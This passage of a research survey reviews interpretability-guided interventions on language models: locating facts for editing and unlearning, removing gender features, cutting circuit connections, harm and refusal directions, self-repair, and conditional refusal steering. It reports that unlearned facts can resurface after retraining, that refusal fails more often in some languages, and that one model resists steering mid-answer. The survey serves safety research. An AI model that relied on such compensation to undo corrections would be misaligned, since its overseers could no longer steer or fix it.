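The team used two sets of facts, CounterFact and a list of 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. For the athletes, they trained linear probes to read the sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so the team treated the MLP blocks in those layers as the lookup stage. Some attention heads also affected how the models represented the sport, but the team left them out, so their version of the lookup stage may be incomplete.

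CounterFact has too many possible answers for probes of this kind. There the team used path patching, which corrupts what one component passes to another and leaves its other connections alone:

1. Corrupt the direct path from each component to the output, and measure how much the gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one changes. Components with a large direct effect belong to extraction.
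2. Corrupt the paths from each MLP block to those extraction components. Blocks that change the gap most by this route belong to lookup.

More common methods, which Guo and colleagues call output tracing, skip the intermediate step and score each part of the model by its effect on the final answer. One is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to choose where ROME should edit. It adds enough noise to the subject's name that the model no longer gives the answer, then restores the original activations in one place and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Another, attribution patching, estimates such effects from gradients.

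Output tracing might favor extraction because the answers for all athletes pass through the same few parts, which each have a large effect on the output. Lookup is spread across several MLP blocks that each add a little.

The evidence for this tendency is clearer for attribution patching than for causal tracing. In a comparison on 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected parts containing 50 to 60% of the extraction-stage weights but only 9% of the lookup-stage weights. Causal tracing selected parts containing 30% of the extraction weights and 36% of the lookup weights. Its choices also depended on the model, as it favored late MLP blocks in Gemma-7B but selected some of the lookup blocks in Gemma-2-9B.

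### What changed when the edit moved earlier

To compare locations fairly, the team trained the same number of weights in the lookup components, the components found by output tracing and a randomly chosen set. They also tried training all MLP blocks or the whole model. In each case, they fine-tuned the model to give new answers, with extra loss terms to preserve its knowledge of other facts and its performance on ordinary text.

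In the main test, 16 or 64 athletes each received a wrong sport. When the team asked about them in the format used for training, every location worked about equally well. The differences appeared in harder tests:

- In multiple-choice questions, the edited model gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often after lookup edits than after the alternatives.
- The team retrained each edited model on the original sports of half the athletes, then asked about the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.
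- Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers after output-tracing edits, but much less well after lookup edits.

The last result may explain the others. If the old sport is still in the residual stream, a different question format can let the model read it another way, and retraining can restore the original way of reading it.

Edits that ignored location, whether to the whole model, all MLP blocks or random parts, resisted retraining nearly as well as edits to lookup. Edits guided by causal tracing did unusually badly, so the gap between 20% and 63% exaggerates the benefit of knowing where lookup happens. A model guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so 20% may mean no real recovery.

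On CounterFact, lookup edits again transferred better to multiple-choice questions and rewordings, and they caused slightly fewer errors on similar facts. But when the team reassigned every athlete in one sport, such as basketball, to golf, the location of the edit made little difference. A plausible reason is that this edit doesn't need to distinguish between basketball players, so a rule that turns "basketball" into "golf" can work almost anywhere along the path.

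### Did other abilities suffer less?

The results so far mostly concern how completely an edit replaces a fact. The most direct evidence on collateral damage is a test in which Guo and colleagues made the models forget every basketball player's sport, then measured their MMLU scores. The second and third columns show how often the model still named basketball, so lower is better.

| Weights changed | Original format | Multiple choice | Other athletes' sports | MMLU |
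|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Changing random components barely affected what the model said about basketball players, so the MMLU score after that change, 61.2%, is probably close to the unedited model's. Compared with that score, editing the lookup components did not lower MMLU performance, and editing the whole model lowered it by less than two points. The multiple-choice scores after editing all MLP blocks or the whole model are also near the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who ignored location would therefore have done almost as well here.

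In another experiment, the team switched off individual weights instead of retraining them. They compared MMLU scores at similar levels of forgetting on multiple-choice questions, which makes the test fairer. On the two athlete tasks, switching off lookup weights lowered MMLU scores the least. On CounterFact, MMLU scores hardly differed between locations, but switching off lookup weights preserved more of the other facts.

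The size of an edit can matter far more than its location. Editing 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-7B at a low learning rate left accuracy on other facts at 98.0% when the edit was limited to lookup components, 98.2% when it was limited to components chosen by causal tracing, and 98.8% when it covered the whole model. At ten times that rate, accuracy was 82.2%, 84.6% and 9.2%. Editing the whole model did more damage at the higher rate because far more weights moved at once. Lookup edits protected other facts no better than causal tracing edits at either rate.

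One reason may be that lookup is itself a shared mechanism. For CounterFact, the lookup blocks held 1.13 billion weights, and they supply facts about many subjects, so moving an edit upstream moves it from one shared part to another. The edit can still be precise if different subjects produce different activations there, but overlap between subjects' keys is already a problem for ROME and its successors.

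### Removing a signal before the shared step

A narrower intervention removes one signal before it reaches the shared step. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried this on classifiers that had learned to rely on gender. The classifiers predicted from a short biography whether the person was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifiers could succeed by detecting gender alone.

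Each classifier consisted of a language model, Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B, and a final linear layer that read its activations. This final layer is the shared step, since it combines signals about gender and profession into one decision. The team's method, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to the classifier's decisions. This left 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
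2. Have a person inspect each feature and mark those irrelevant to the profession. There were 55 in Pythia and 43 in Gemma, many of them related to gender.
3. Set those features to zero.
4. If needed, retrain the final layer on the original training data.

The team then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows how often the output matched the person's profession and how often it matched their gender. A 50% gender match means the output carried no information about gender.

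| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Without the neurons most linked to gender | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT, final layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

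SHIFT with retraining did about as well as training on balanced data, although the retraining used the same biased examples as before. Removing an equal number of random features changed almost nothing.

Removing neurons worked poorly even though the team chose them using labels from the balanced data, which SHIFT never used. The neurons most responsible for detecting gender also helped identify the profession, so removing them damaged both. Features separated the two signals well enough that the team could remove gender and keep profession.

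In Gemma, SHIFT alone left profession accuracy at 76.0%, well below the 95.0% possible. Retraining only the final layer closed this gap, which shows that the activations still contained the information about profession but the final layer had weighted it badly.

Marks and colleagues measured collateral damage only within this classification task. A language model also uses gender features to predict pronouns, and some of the removed features made words associated with women more likely. Removing these features permanently from a chatbot would probably harm its writing about women. The method was safe here partly because nothing else depended on the altered activations.

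### Cutting a connection instead of a component

A signal can have several users even when only one of them causes trouble. Suppose the toy network's detector A feeds both the copying mechanism M and another part, N, which counts repeated lines. M receives A + B + C, and N receives A. Setting A to zero stops the loop but breaks the counting. Cutting only the connection from A to M leaves

M's input = B + C, N's input = A

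so the counting continues, and M can still copy quotations and code names.

Each component of a transformer reads a sum of earlier components' outputs. An experimenter can cut the connection between two components by removing one output from the sum that the later component reads, while leaving it in place for all the others. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) used this method in *Circuit Breaking* to reduce toxic writing in GPT-2 small, which has 11,611 such connections between its attention heads, MLP blocks, input and output.

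To choose which connections to cut, they assigned each one a number between 1 (intact) and 0 (cut). Training adjusted these numbers to raise the loss on toxic forum posts while keeping the loss on ordinary web text low, with a penalty that kept the number of cuts small. They then rounded each number to 0 or 1. One version replaced the missing signals with zero and cut 12 connections, while another replaced them with their average values and cut 84.

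The table compares these with fine-tuning on a similar objective and with task arithmetic, which trains a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts the resulting change in weights. A separate classifier scored the toxicity of the text that the models wrote after toxic prompts, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Toxicity | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
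| No change | 0.453 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.009 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Cutting 12 connections clearly did better than task arithmetic. It lowered the typical probability of the correct token in ordinary text by under 2%, while task arithmetic lowered it by about 15% and reduced toxicity slightly less. Fine-tuning almost eliminated toxicity, but much of its damage appeared only when the context resembled the target. It seemed harmless on ordinary text, but when the same kind of text followed a toxic passage, the typical probability of the correct token fell to about a sixteenth of its original value.

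The cuts left far more toxicity than fine-tuning did, so the experiment doesn't show which method would do less damage if both reduced toxicity equally. The edited models could still predict toxic text about as well as before, although the cuts were partly meant to make them worse at it. The team tested other abilities only by measuring how well the models predicted web text, which came from the same source used to choose the cuts. This may explain why the loss on web text fell slightly after 84 cuts, since training rewarded cuts that improved prediction.

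### Does it help to know where a model stores a fact?

Several studies have questioned whether finding the right location helps at all. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to estimate how much each MLP layer in GPT-J contributed to recalling each of 652 CounterFact facts that the model knew. They then edited every fact at nine layers and checked whether edits worked better at the layers with higher estimated contributions.

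Tracing effects didn't predict editing success. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded so often that tracing had little variation to explain. ROME's average score for inserting the new answer was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in success even for other editing methods, whose success varied more, and for attempts to erase a fact rather than replace it. It was also no better at predicting whether an edit would cause collateral damage to similar facts.

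Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. Tracing finds where the model carries a fact, but that is not necessarily the best place to intervene to change its output.

#### A test with a known location

Causal tracing might simply have pointed to the wrong places. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ruled this out by deciding in advance where a model would store some facts. They used 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B:

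1. Train the whole model on 90% of the questions, the retain set.
2. Choose a random 10% of the MLP neurons, and teach the model the remaining questions by changing only what those neurons write to the residual stream.
3. Unlearn those questions by changing either the same neurons or a different random 10%.

With four unlearning methods and five random seeds for each, the team found no significant difference in the trade-off between forgetting and retention when they changed the neurons that had learned the facts rather than other neurons. If location mattered, changing the neurons that had learned the facts should have caused more forgetting and less damage. For one of the methods on Llama, the trade-off score was 0.619 for those neurons and 0.625 for the others, where higher is better.

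When the team trained the wrong neurons to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never been trained on the forgotten questions, they came about as close as the right neurons did. Evidently, several sets of weights can make the same correction.

The facts in this experiment entered the model artificially, and Lee and colleagues note that ordinary training, which changes all the weights, might give a different result. They also considered only MLP blocks.

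#### LACUNA

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about location. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers therefore knew exactly which weights an unlearning method should change to remove the three groups in the forget set.

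They measured precision as the chance that unlearning changed a weight from the forget region more than one from outside it. A method that ignores location scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. They tested AlphaEdit; MemFlex, which looks for the relevant weights itself; and SimNPO, which can change any weight. For comparison, they included an "oracle" method restricted to the correct weights.

The table shows the range across the four kinds of data for the 7-billion-weight model. "Forget set" is the share of tokens the model still got right in the answers it was meant to forget, and "retained answers" is the average probability it gave to the correct answers about other people.

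| Method | Precision | Forget set | Retained answers | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.50 | 14.3–46.5% | 0.2–1.7% | +0.1 to +0.4 |
| MemFlex | 0.50 | 0.1–9.9% | 0.0–25.2% | −1.5 to +0.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.51–0.52 | 0.6–9.8% | 100% | −30.8 to −25.1 |
| Oracle | 0.91 | 0.0–11.0% | 99.6–99.9% | −1.5 to +0.7 |

Only the oracle did well on every measure. MemFlex removed about as much knowledge with no greater loss on MMLU, but it greatly reduced the model's confidence in the answers it should have kept. SimNPO protected those answers but badly damaged general knowledge. In the smaller model, though, it lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points on MMLU, so imprecision doesn't inevitably cause a large loss.

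The oracle also differs from SimNPO in more than location. It uses a different objective, and in the larger model it had half the learning rate. It also had a built-in advantage because the retained people's data occupied separate weights that it could not change. The comparison lacks a control that applies the oracle's method to an equally large random set of weights. When Lee and colleagues ran that kind of control in their own experiment, the benefit of the correct location disappeared.

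LACUNA did test whether forgotten information returns after further training, which they had not. The researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model on data about people outside both sets, then asked it about each forgotten person 200 times. The oracle leaked the least for email addresses, but SimNPO resisted leaking phone and license numbers just as well as the oracle, even though its precision was barely above 0.5. The few email addresses that leaked from the larger model after either method belonged mostly to the same people, so some items may be hard to remove with any method. Cheng, Chen and colleagues, in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, propose that how hard an item is to remove depends partly on the circuits that encode it.

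### Three meanings of "the right place"

Most of the negative results that seem to contradict Guo and colleagues test something else. Lee and colleagues drew both the correct and incorrect neurons at random from the whole model, so each set should have contained a similar mixture of lookup and extraction. Their experiment compared different weights while keeping the stage of recall roughly constant. LACUNA scattered its regions across nearly all layers, so it doesn't compare stages either.

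Hase and colleagues compared layers, but they judged each location by causal tracing, which both they and Guo and colleagues found to be a poor guide. The two studies agree in practice, because Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the tracing results for individual facts and always edit an early-to-middle MLP layer, which is roughly where lookup happens.

The studies also used different tests of success. Lee and colleagues measured how well the models had forgotten but did not retrain them afterward. Hase and colleagues checked only the original questions and close rewordings. Guo and colleagues also found little difference on the original questions. An override in a late layer can change those answers even if the model can still give the old fact when the question is asked in another format.

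Other work supports the idea that many unlearning methods hide information rather than remove it. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), Hong, Yu and colleagues found that existing methods barely changed the weight vectors that encoded a concept, whereas ablating those vectors removed the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues reserved weights for a subject during training and then deleted them. Relearning the subject took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU. The methods compared differ in more than location, but the results make it plausible that acting at the source produces more lasting changes.

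The evidence that acting where information enters also reduces collateral damage is weaker. The MMLU differences in *Mechanistic Unlearning* were small, and when the location was known exactly, Lee and colleagues found no advantage in the trade-off with retention. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Boglioni and colleagues tested written math, where performance fell more than on multiple-choice questions under several kinds of steering and editing. Both the edits to the lookup stage and the edits they outperformed could therefore have caused damage that MMLU missed.

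## Does changing a detector change the behavior?

Changing an upstream signal works only if that signal controls the behavior, as detector A did in the toy network. Researchers usually find detectors in real language models by looking for activity that accompanies a condition, such as a harmful request, but this doesn't show that the activity drives the response. Successful edits to stored facts and gender features show that some upstream signals do control behavior. Others detect a condition almost perfectly, yet changing them has very little effect on the behavior.

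### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately for sparse autoencoder features. They first multiply a feature's direction by the model's output weights, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. Each feature then gets two scores:

- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. A feature with a high input score tracks what the text contains.
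- The output score comes from amplifying the feature while the model reads "In my experience,". If the best-ranked token on the list then has rank r out of V tokens and probability p, the score is the rise in (1 − r/V)p. A feature with a high output score changes what the model produces.

The team scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Most had an input score or an output score near zero, and only a few scored high on both. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" (input score 0.82), but amplifying it had no useful effect and eventually made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a feature in layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 made the model write coherently about hair.

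The benchmark AxBench was used to test whether the output score helps with steering. A judge model rates steered answers on how well they express the concept, how fluent they are and how well they follow the instruction, and the combined score runs from 0 to 2. LoRA, one of the comparison methods, trains a small set of added weights.

| Method, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as first published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
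| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published scores. Their own rerun is a fairer baseline for measuring what selection adds. Compared with that rerun, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

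The output score also misses control by features like detector A in the toy network. The score measures how much a feature raises the probability of its own words as the next token. Detector A has no words of its own, so it would score zero even though it controls the copying. A low output score is therefore a reason to doubt that amplifying a feature will bring up its topic, but it doesn't rule out the feature as an upstream target.

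Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found more agreement between what features detect and what they do when used for steering. They labeled features using Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged by topic, so a feature that was active in posts tagged "baseball" and inactive in others was labeled "baseball". Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored close to LoRA on AxBench, though prompting still did better. Requiring a minimum output score helped only modestly, so many features chosen for what they detect also had the matching effect. The researchers had tuned their selection settings on steering results at layer 32, so selection there didn't rely on detection alone, but the method also worked at layer 17, where they had done no tuning. They may have found more control because their labels depend on whole posts about a topic, while the input score depends on single tokens.

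### Accurate detectors with little control

Topics may be an easy case, since recognizing baseball and writing about it involve many of the same words. Recognizing that a question has no answer has less in common with declining to answer it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about invented subjects, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated invented from real subjects perfectly, yet the model still made up answers to roughly 70% of the questions about invented ones.

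The researchers tried to strengthen the signal for "invented" by adding the average difference between the two kinds of question, but the model made up more answers. They attribute this to a mechanism that copies the name in the question and overwhelms the signal. One sparse autoencoder feature was active for 88% of the invented subjects and none of the real ones, but strengthening it did not make the model decline, even at 50 times its usual strength.

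Adding another direction worked better, reducing made-up answers to about 40%. This direction came from the output weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately". Galeone and colleagues also call it a detection direction, but they built it from words the model writes, so its partial success provides little evidence about whether detectors control behavior.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found a similar gap in medicine. Probes could distinguish clinical hazards from other cases almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.982, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the best of four intervention methods corrected fewer than a quarter of the hazards the model had missed.

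A detector can also be a shared mechanism. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe detected these failures with 71.6% accuracy, but always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7%. With such a weak probe, it is not very surprising that none of 29 steering setups reduced the failures. About 88% of the failure direction coincided with a general direction for correct versus incorrect answers, and steering along that shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Erasing the failure signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions did no harm. Since both steering and erasing lowered accuracy, moving upstream would not have avoided collateral damage here.

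Part of a detector may affect the model's behavior even if the rest doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder features. The model was asked to judge statements true or false but told to answer incorrectly. Some features were important both to the probe and to the model's choice of answer, as estimated from gradients. Ablating 16 of these flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features important only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

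The difference is partly due to selection, because the first group included only features with a high estimated effect on the answer. The difference was also smaller (12.2% against 8.5%) when the team chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Flipping answers didn't make them more truthful. In one test, 86 of 90 flips went from "true" to "false", regardless of which answer was correct.

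### Detecting harm and writing a refusal

The steps between a detector and a behavior are easiest to see in refusal. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages that refuses harmful requests less reliably in the Indian languages. They wanted to know whether the model fails to detect the harm or detects it but doesn't refuse.

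Each language's harm direction is the average difference in activations between harmful prompts and matched harmless ones. In the middle layers, the English direction had a cosine of about 0.9 with those for the Indian languages, so the model represents harm in much the same way in all of them. The difference in activations between refusing and complying was small in the early layers and very large in the last ones, and its cosine with the harm direction never exceeded 0.10. The model detects harm in the middle layers and produces the refusal in the late ones, using nearly orthogonal directions for the two.

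Next they added the harm direction at layer 10 and estimated at later layers how likely refusal words had become:

| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability of refusal words (nats) | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

At layer 10, steering made refusal words about 5.5 times as likely. But at the output, they were only about a quarter as likely as without steering.

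The harm detector can still affect refusal. When the researchers added the same direction at every step while the model wrote its answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same length produced refusals in only about 13% of the harmful cases. This may be because each addition slightly changes what the model writes, and the model then reads that text when it chooses the next word.

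Weak detection may partly explain the gap between languages. The harm signal was about one and a half times as large in English as in the other languages, and strengthening it restored many refusals. Kompella and Mahajan's conclusion that the gap is not a failure of detection therefore seems a little too strong.

Changing the late layers can also restore refusals. Halving the output of the last attention layer, which normally works against refusal, restored 54% of them, but it raised perplexity by 9% and made the model refuse one of 35 harmless prompts. Doubling the output of the late block that writes the refusal more than doubled perplexity. The researchers didn't measure perplexity when they steered the harm direction, so we can't yet tell whether changing the detector does less collateral damage than changing the late layers. They also tested steering throughout the answer in only this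 one model.

These results show that the angle between two directions is weak evidence of whether one influences the other. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that in two Qwen3 models, the directions for needing a tool and for calling one are nearly orthogonal where the first would have to influence the second. This suggests a weak link but doesn't establish one, because the harm direction in Sarvam-30B was just as far from the refusal direction and still had an effect.

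#### Which of the two is wrong?

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in other chat models. They took the first from the last token of the user's instruction and the second from the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

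To tell the two apart, they added a question to the instruction asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the models had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". With a harmless instruction, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The first result is persuasive because a push toward refusing would not produce "Certainly". The second is weaker because models also use "No" to refuse, so the refusal direction could have produced that reply directly and hidden a change in the model's judgment.

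The distinction matters when a developer wants to fix mistaken refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can represent an instruction as harmless and refuse it anyway. Making the harm detector more accurate wouldn't fix that mistake, because the detector is already right and the error occurs somewhere between it and the refusal.

### Several detectors for one behavior

Suppose the toy network had two loop detectors, A₁ and A₂, and M copied if either was on. Setting either detector to zero would change nothing, because the other would still start the loop. A developer who tested them one at a time would dismiss both, although setting both to zero at once would stop the loop.

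Harm detection may have several such parts. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. A developer could perhaps use this variation to make refusal more reliable in one neglected category without affecting the rest. But testing one category would then show little about the others.

Other behaviors also have several sources. Mahaut and Franzon found that loops involved partly different heads depending on how the loops began, and Li and Subramani found that the features that select a name changed from sentence to sentence. Galeone and colleagues built two directions that each separated invented from real subjects almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. This shows that the information is available in several places, but the model may not use all of them.

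### Later layers that compensate

Even if a part normally drives a behavior, removing it may have little effect because later parts make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw this when they ablated one attention layer and another compensated. Researchers call it self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families on ordinary text, even when they replaced the output of only one head. They measure it as

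self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have restored 0.3. The amount restored varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the restoration came from normalization, which rescales the residual stream before later parts read it. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains.

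In GPT-2 small, three heads are largely responsible for naming the right person in the indirect object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the correct name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate effects.

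Ordinary tests can miss such backups because removing one from the intact model does almost nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore compare two measurements for each head:

growth = effect of removing it after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

Ranking heads by this growth identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads caused similar damage but did not reveal the backups, so the backups are specific to the three main heads.

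#### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that the compensating parts were never dormant. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion weights factual statements to judge true or false. In each model, one or two neurons supplied over half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers changed the signal in those neurons gradually and measured what later parts contributed. Most followed a straight line:

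contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. If own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, for example, the part lowers the score by 1 in the normal model and raises it by 0.5 when the signal is gone. An experimenter who compared only those two points would think a backup had switched on, even though the part followed the same rule throughout.

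Of the 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 52 were counterweights and 16 moved with the signal. This ratio may not hold elsewhere, because the team had selected directions that write words about truth or falsity. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads the team could test were also counterweights. If this account is right, compensation also weakens small changes, and a developer could measure that compensation without removing anything.

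Models can also compensate for a change while generating text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic. In 3.8% of cases, the model interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Ablating 26 related features made repeated attempts at an answer 25% less common. This resistance doesn't distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering, so it could also undo a correction.

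Most of these experiments removed parts that write answers, not detectors. A change to an earlier layer passes through more layers that could compensate for it, but nobody has shown that compensation caused the harm direction's effect to fade in Sarvam-30B.

### Testing a detector before choosing it

Before choosing a detector as the target, a developer should show that changing it alone moves the behavior on varied inputs. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why the inputs need to vary. For a small push along a direction, they write the change in the probability of a concept's words as a product:

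change ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the output overall, and alignment is how well that change favors the concept's words. Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of those words before the push. It is 0.5 when q is one half and 0.01 when q is 1 in 10,000, so the same push has 50 times less effect when q is 1 in 10,000.

Capacity, responsiveness and alignment all depend on the text. Across 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept. Changing a detector may therefore have the intended effect on one set of prompts but no effect, or the opposite effect, on another. If the behavior was never likely on the prompts tested, a null result is only weak evidence that the detector doesn't influence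 it.

A convincing test would have four parts:

1. Change only the detector, and compare the result with a random change of the same size.
2. Use different wordings, topics and, where relevant, languages, including inputs where the behavior should stay the same.
3. Let the model write full answers with the change in place throughout, since a single prediction would have missed the effect in Sarvam-30B.
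4. If nothing happens, look for other detectors and for later parts that compensate, and change them together with the first one before ruling it out.

The harm direction in Sarvam-30B passes much of this test. It restored refusals in several languages, outperformed a random direction, and rarely affected harmless prompts. The signal for invented subjects in Gemma 2 2B fails the first step of the test.

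It may be possible to improve a detector that fails to change behavior. Shafran and Geva trained probes using only the directions that the model's output is sensitive to, typically about 1% of the available dimensions. Detection accuracy fell by just 3%, while steering with the new probes worked 17 to 118% better, depending on the model.

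## Can a detector decide when to intervene?

A detector can be useful even if changing it has no effect on the behavior. In conditional steering, the developer leaves the detector alone and changes the shared mechanism only when the detector's reading indicates that steering is needed. In the toy network, this would mean setting M to zero only when A outputs 1. Quotation and code completion would work normally the rest of the time, even if A accompanied loops without causing them.

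Some signals that don't produce the intended behavior when changed directly could still be used to detect when to intervene. Strengthening the signal for invented subjects in Gemma 2 2B did not make the model decline to answer, but a probe that reads this signal could trigger the addition of a different vector that does. Intervening only when needed could prevent a large loss of capability, since O'Brien and colleagues found that constantly steering a refusal feature nearly halved Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score.

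### How CAST works

Many later designs build on conditional activation steering (CAST), or compare themselves with it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used it to make seven chat models refuse harmful requests more reliably:

1. Extract a behavior vector v. Attach typical refusals and typical compliant openings to 100 ordinary instructions, average the activations over those openings, and take the direction along which the combined set varies most.
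2. Extract a condition vector c in the same way from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, averaging over the whole prompt.
3. Search for the layer and threshold that best separate the two kinds of prompt, and for whether steering should start above or below that threshold.
4. When a new prompt arrives, measure how closely its activation h lines up with c.
5. If the result is on the right side of the threshold, add αv at the chosen layers for every token of the answer.

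The update is

h′ = h + f(s)αv

where f(s) is 1 if the similarity s passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues define s as the cosine between h and its projection onto c. Apart from a nonlinear function that they add in practice, this equals |h·c| / (‖h‖‖c‖), the ordinary cosine without its sign. In Hermes 2 Pro, the check takes place at layer 7, and steering starts when s is *below* 0.048. The condition vector therefore doesn't have to point toward harm. It only has to give harmful and harmless prompts different readings.

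The table shows how often each model refused 450 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts.

| Model | Harmful: none / constant / CAST | Harmless: none / constant / CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% / 100% / 90.7% | 0.0% / 96.4% / 2.2% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% / 77.1% / 69.8% | 0.6% / 46.0% / 1.8% |
| OLMo | 53.1% / 93.3% / 86.2% | 5.2% / 89.6% / 6.0% |
| Zephyr | 35.8% / 99.3% / 88.2% | 0.2% / 94.8% / 6.8% |
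| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% / 98.0% / 83.3% | 1.0% / 91.8% / 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% / 84.4% / 86.7% | 3.0% / 80.6% / 3.2% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% / 99.1% / 83.3% | 2.4% / 98.6% / 3.0% |

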